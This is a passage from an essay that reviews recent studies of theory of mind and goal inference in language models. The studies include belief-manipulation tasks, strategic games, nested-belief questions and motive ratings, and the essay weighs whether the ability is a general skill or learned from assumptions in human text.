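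Stronger models seem to have largely closed this gap. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) in effect put the model in Anne's position. The model had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms, without telling them anything. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and the model could have up to three goals at once.

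The study tested six models on 600 tasks and gave each task to one of 40 people, who used a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. When the goals involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the tasks than on questions about equivalent stories, but Slater and colleagues couldn't confirm a difference for GPT-5. However, GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the same problem moved to a different setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding.

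Creating a false belief requires understanding what others can see, whether the purpose is to help or deceive them. But the characters in this study only went where the model sent them and observed what happened there. They had no wishes, so a model could get a perfect score without any understanding of what people want.

### Opponents and partners

Games test whether a model can learn about another player from experience. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chose each day whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that tried to anticipate the player's reactions. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned much less, but all three improved when the researchers asked them to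 predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

A language model can earn more in this game without predicting the employer well. GPT-4.1 did predict the employer better than chance, but Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, and its average payoff still rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Across the groups, players that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have become harder to exploit.

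In a version of rock, paper, scissors, GPT-5 did better than people against opponents of varying sophistication. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models to its choices and found that it adapted to each opponent by reasoning more or fewer steps ahead.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (*Beyond Successful Play*, 2026) separated playing well from understanding the opponent by using algorithms as opponents and looking up their beliefs. In their version of hide-and-seek, each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. Some of the opponents kept a running estimate of where the other player would go next.

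GPT-5.4 was poor at working out that estimate from the record of earlier rounds. On average, its answers were further from the truth than a constant answer of "50 per cent" would have been. A program trained specially for the task did better with the same records, so the records did contain useful information. GPT-5.4 was much better at using a belief than at discovering one. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed, it chose the best move in 96 per cent of decisions, compared with 67 per cent when they didn't. The difference is large, though the comparison covered only 54 decisions in each condition.

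In cooperative games, players may also need to track what their partner doesn't know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players the same four words and asked them to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one player is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If both know each other's jobs, "salt" is a sensible choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's job, the sailor has no reason to think of baking, so both should choose "anchor". If neither knows the other's job, "time" is best because it is unrelated to either.

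Gemini 3.1 Pro was right nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the 13 other models, which were smaller, were right only 20 to 30 per cent of the time in the second. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless it was instructed to think about what its partner knew. The usual mistake was to choose a word connected with the player's own job, much as a young child assumes that Sally knows where the marble is.

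Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, which may have helped it. Rocca and colleagues decided in advance which choice was rational, and they did not test whether human players would make it. Many people told they are bakers might well choose "oven" too.

### Where newer models still struggle

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models in these studies with questions like "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Earlier tests had used such questions, but many were easier than they looked. If all four people watched the cake move together, the answer is wherever it went, and the model doesn't have to track each person's beliefs separately. The paper found that only 2.5 per cent of the four-layer questions in one well-known test required a separate event for each layer, and it used new questions that all did.

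GPT-6 Sol answered 92 per cent of the new one-layer questions correctly but only 32.5 per cent of those with four layers. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 69.5 and 16 per cent. Both models answered without extended reasoning. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 42 per cent of the four-layer questions about written stories correctly.

These scores don't show that people have something the models lack. In a small pilot study, people answered only 6.7 per cent of the four-layer questions correctly, although they could not reread the stories.

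Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping records. In another version of the test, the model only had to list who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then worked out the answer from the list. With this help, GPT-6 Sol's score on the four-layer questions rose to 76 per cent. A program that follows a few rules about who saw what can therefore do much of the reasoning about nested beliefs.

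*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) describes another problem that looks more like poor memory than a failure to understand minds. Six older models could usually identify what someone currently believed, but were worse at identifying what the person had believed before changing their mind.

### What motives do models see?

Like the tests for children and adults, most of these tests take the character's goal for granted. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked why someone had acted, which is much closer to goal modelling. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either says nothing or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. People and models rated how far he acted out of duty, concern for others, self-interest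 or a wish to harm the colleague.

The models' ratings broadly followed the human pattern. Both people and Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, rated Dr Bauer as most hostile when he went to the press and least motivated by duty when he stayed silent. But when he reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated him higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and hostility, by about 0.1 to 1.7 points on a six-point scale.

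The models weren't necessarily wrong, because Dr Bauer is fictional and the story doesn't say why he did it. People may be too cynical, like the husbands and wives who expected their spouses to claim too much credit.

Wu and Shi also found that Gemma could recognise spite, but rarely did so unless the story gave a reason for it. They gave the model a similar story about an insurance employee and had it complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. At most 1 per cent of its answers mentioned a wish to harm his colleagues, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence that gave him a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent, depending on what he did.

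They then trained simple classifiers to detect motives in Gemma's internal activity, as Jiao and colleagues had done with chess concepts in Maia-2. The classifiers found little sign that Gemma attributed hostile or selfish motives to Dr Bauer when he reported the fraud, so its ratings didn't mask a more negative view of him. They also found weaker signs of duty and concern for others than the ratings indicated. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may explain why Gemma's ratings were more favourable than its internal activity suggested.

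Wu and Shi compare their result to an earlier finding that language models overestimate how rational people are. A model that does this may mistake people's errors for preferences.

Language models may also contain more information about people than they use when inferring goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested goal inference in scenarios where someone searches a flat for objects. A system that combined a language model with explicit inverse planning inferred the person's goal more accurately than GPT-4 did alone. GPT-4 may already have contained the relevant information about what people look for and where they look, but been worse at weighing the possible goals against one another.

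### General learning or inherited assumptions?

These results suggest that the best language models understand people well enough in many situations, but not reliably in all of them. Nobody designed a part of the network for understanding minds. The same kind of training that taught the models grammar and chemistry also taught them that someone with a grudge may want revenge. On one view, this is enough to show that the skill is generic, because a general learner can acquire it from data.

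On the other view, the models succeeded because of what their training data contained. Human writing is full of people explaining themselves and each other, which supplies the information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour leaves out. Someone who only watches a man go out without his keys can't tell whether he wanted to leave them behind. But a writer who says "he forgot his keys" tells the reader it was a mistake, and one who says "she gave in and had another cigarette" separates what the smoker did from what she wanted on reflection. To predict such sentences, a model has to learn when people write "forgot", "gave in" or "decided", and so it learns the assumptions people make about how goals lead to actions.

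This second account seems right about what the models learn the skill from, and it is compatible with the first, which is about how they learn it. Goal modelling may be easy to learn, but only with the right information. That would support reading (c), that the skill needs information or assumptions that general reasoning doesn't supply. It would also count against the idea that those assumptions must be built into the learner.

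Supporters of the second account could reply that if our evolved ancestors hadn't been able to understand each other, there would have been nothing for the models to read. This is a fair point, but it leaves open how human writers acquired that ability. Heyes thinks that children, like language models, learn about beliefs largely from what others say. Language models are evidence that learning from words can work, at least with vastly more words than any child hears, but not that children learn this way. Babies expect a reaching hand to have a goal long before they can follow a conversation.

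### Training on mathematics and code

One way to test the second account would be to train a model only on mathematics and code and see how well it understands people. The training data would still contain some information about human goals, because programmers leave comments explaining what they were trying to do, and many mathematics textbooks include problems about people who want something, such as a shopper working out how many apples she can afford. The model would also need to learn enough ordinary language to follow the questions.

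The closest evidence comes from models trained first on human text and then on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. If understanding people depended mostly on general reasoning, this extra training should make the models better at understanding people.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five of these reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three sets of social questions, with mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 answered 55 per cent of the questions on nested beliefs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. On a broader test that included desires and intentions, R1 scored slightly higher than V3, at 80 per cent to 76. OpenAI's o3 fell from 84 to 69 per cent on nested beliefs when it reasoned for longer. Gong and colleagues conclude that social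 reasoning needs abilities beyond those that help with mathematics.

Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. They limited most answers to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's errors on nested beliefs were concentrated in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before it finished. The models might also have done better without a list of possible answers to choose from. R1's score on nested beliefs rose to 69 per cent when the list was removed.

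By contrast, de Haan and colleagues found that Claude handled altered stories better when it reasoned first. They think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of social understanding. This seems the most natural reading of both studies. But all these models had been trained on a great deal of text about people before their extra training, so their scores can't show what mathematics and code would teach on their own.

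Training directly on social questions hasn't settled the matter either. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that such training raised the scores of models from the Qwen family, but the smallest models improved without producing any intelligible reasoning. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a small model learned quirks of its training questions and got worse at some other questions. Higher scores after such training may therefore reflect patterns in the questions more than an ability to model minds.

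### Agents that aren't like people

Another test would be to ask language models about agents whose minds are very different from ours. A model that had learned a general method for inferring goals should be able to apply it to any agent, given enough evidence about how that agent makes decisions. A model that had only absorbed assumptions about people should do much worse with an agent that wanted something no person would want, or pursued ordinary goals in a very strange way.

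GPT-5.4's trouble with hide-and-seek is some evidence that unfamiliar minds are harder for models to understand. When Xie and colleagues gave it the rules by which an opponent updated its beliefs, it could usually calculate what the opponent would do next, but it struggled when it had to work out the opponent's beliefs from play alone. However, GPT-5 did better than people did when playing rock, paper, scissors against the algorithms.

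Neither study really tests whether models can infer unfamiliar goals, because the models knew what their opponents were trying to do. Some of the algorithms were also based on theories of how people reason about one another, so they weren't very alien. A better test would hide the goal and compare the model with both people and a program designed for the task. People might fail too, since Armstrong expects the human modules to work badly on minds unlike our own.

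| Possible result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A model trained only on mathematics and code understands people well | The skill is generic, and reading (c) is wrong or needs only very general assumptions |
| The same model reasons well but misunderstands people | Reading (c), because it lacks information about people |
| A model trained on human text can also infer the goals of very strange agents | The model has learned a general method, which weakens reading (c) |
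| It can infer people's goals but not those of strange agents, even with plenty of evidence | Reading (c), because it relies on assumptions about people |
| Disabling part of a network ruins its ability to infer goals and leaves other reasoning intact | Reading (b) for that network, although the mechanism came from learning |

The last of these would be an artificial version of the patient neuropsychologists haven't found, someone who reasons well but can't tell what others want. Researchers can disable parts of a network on purpose and repeat the experiment as often as they like. A positive result still wouldn't show that human brains are organised the same way.

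None of these results would be much evidence for or against reading (a), that evolution selected for the skill in humans. Aeroplanes fly without having evolved to, but that is no reason to doubt that natural selection shaped birds' wings for flight.

Language models are also a poor test of reading (d), that an agent can act effectively without the skill. They learn about people as a side effect of learning from human text, so we can't easily use them to find out how an agent would manage without that knowledge. The model trained only on mathematics and code would be a better test. If it misunderstood people but could still achieve a wide range of goals in the world, it would support reading (d) much better than Deep Blue does.
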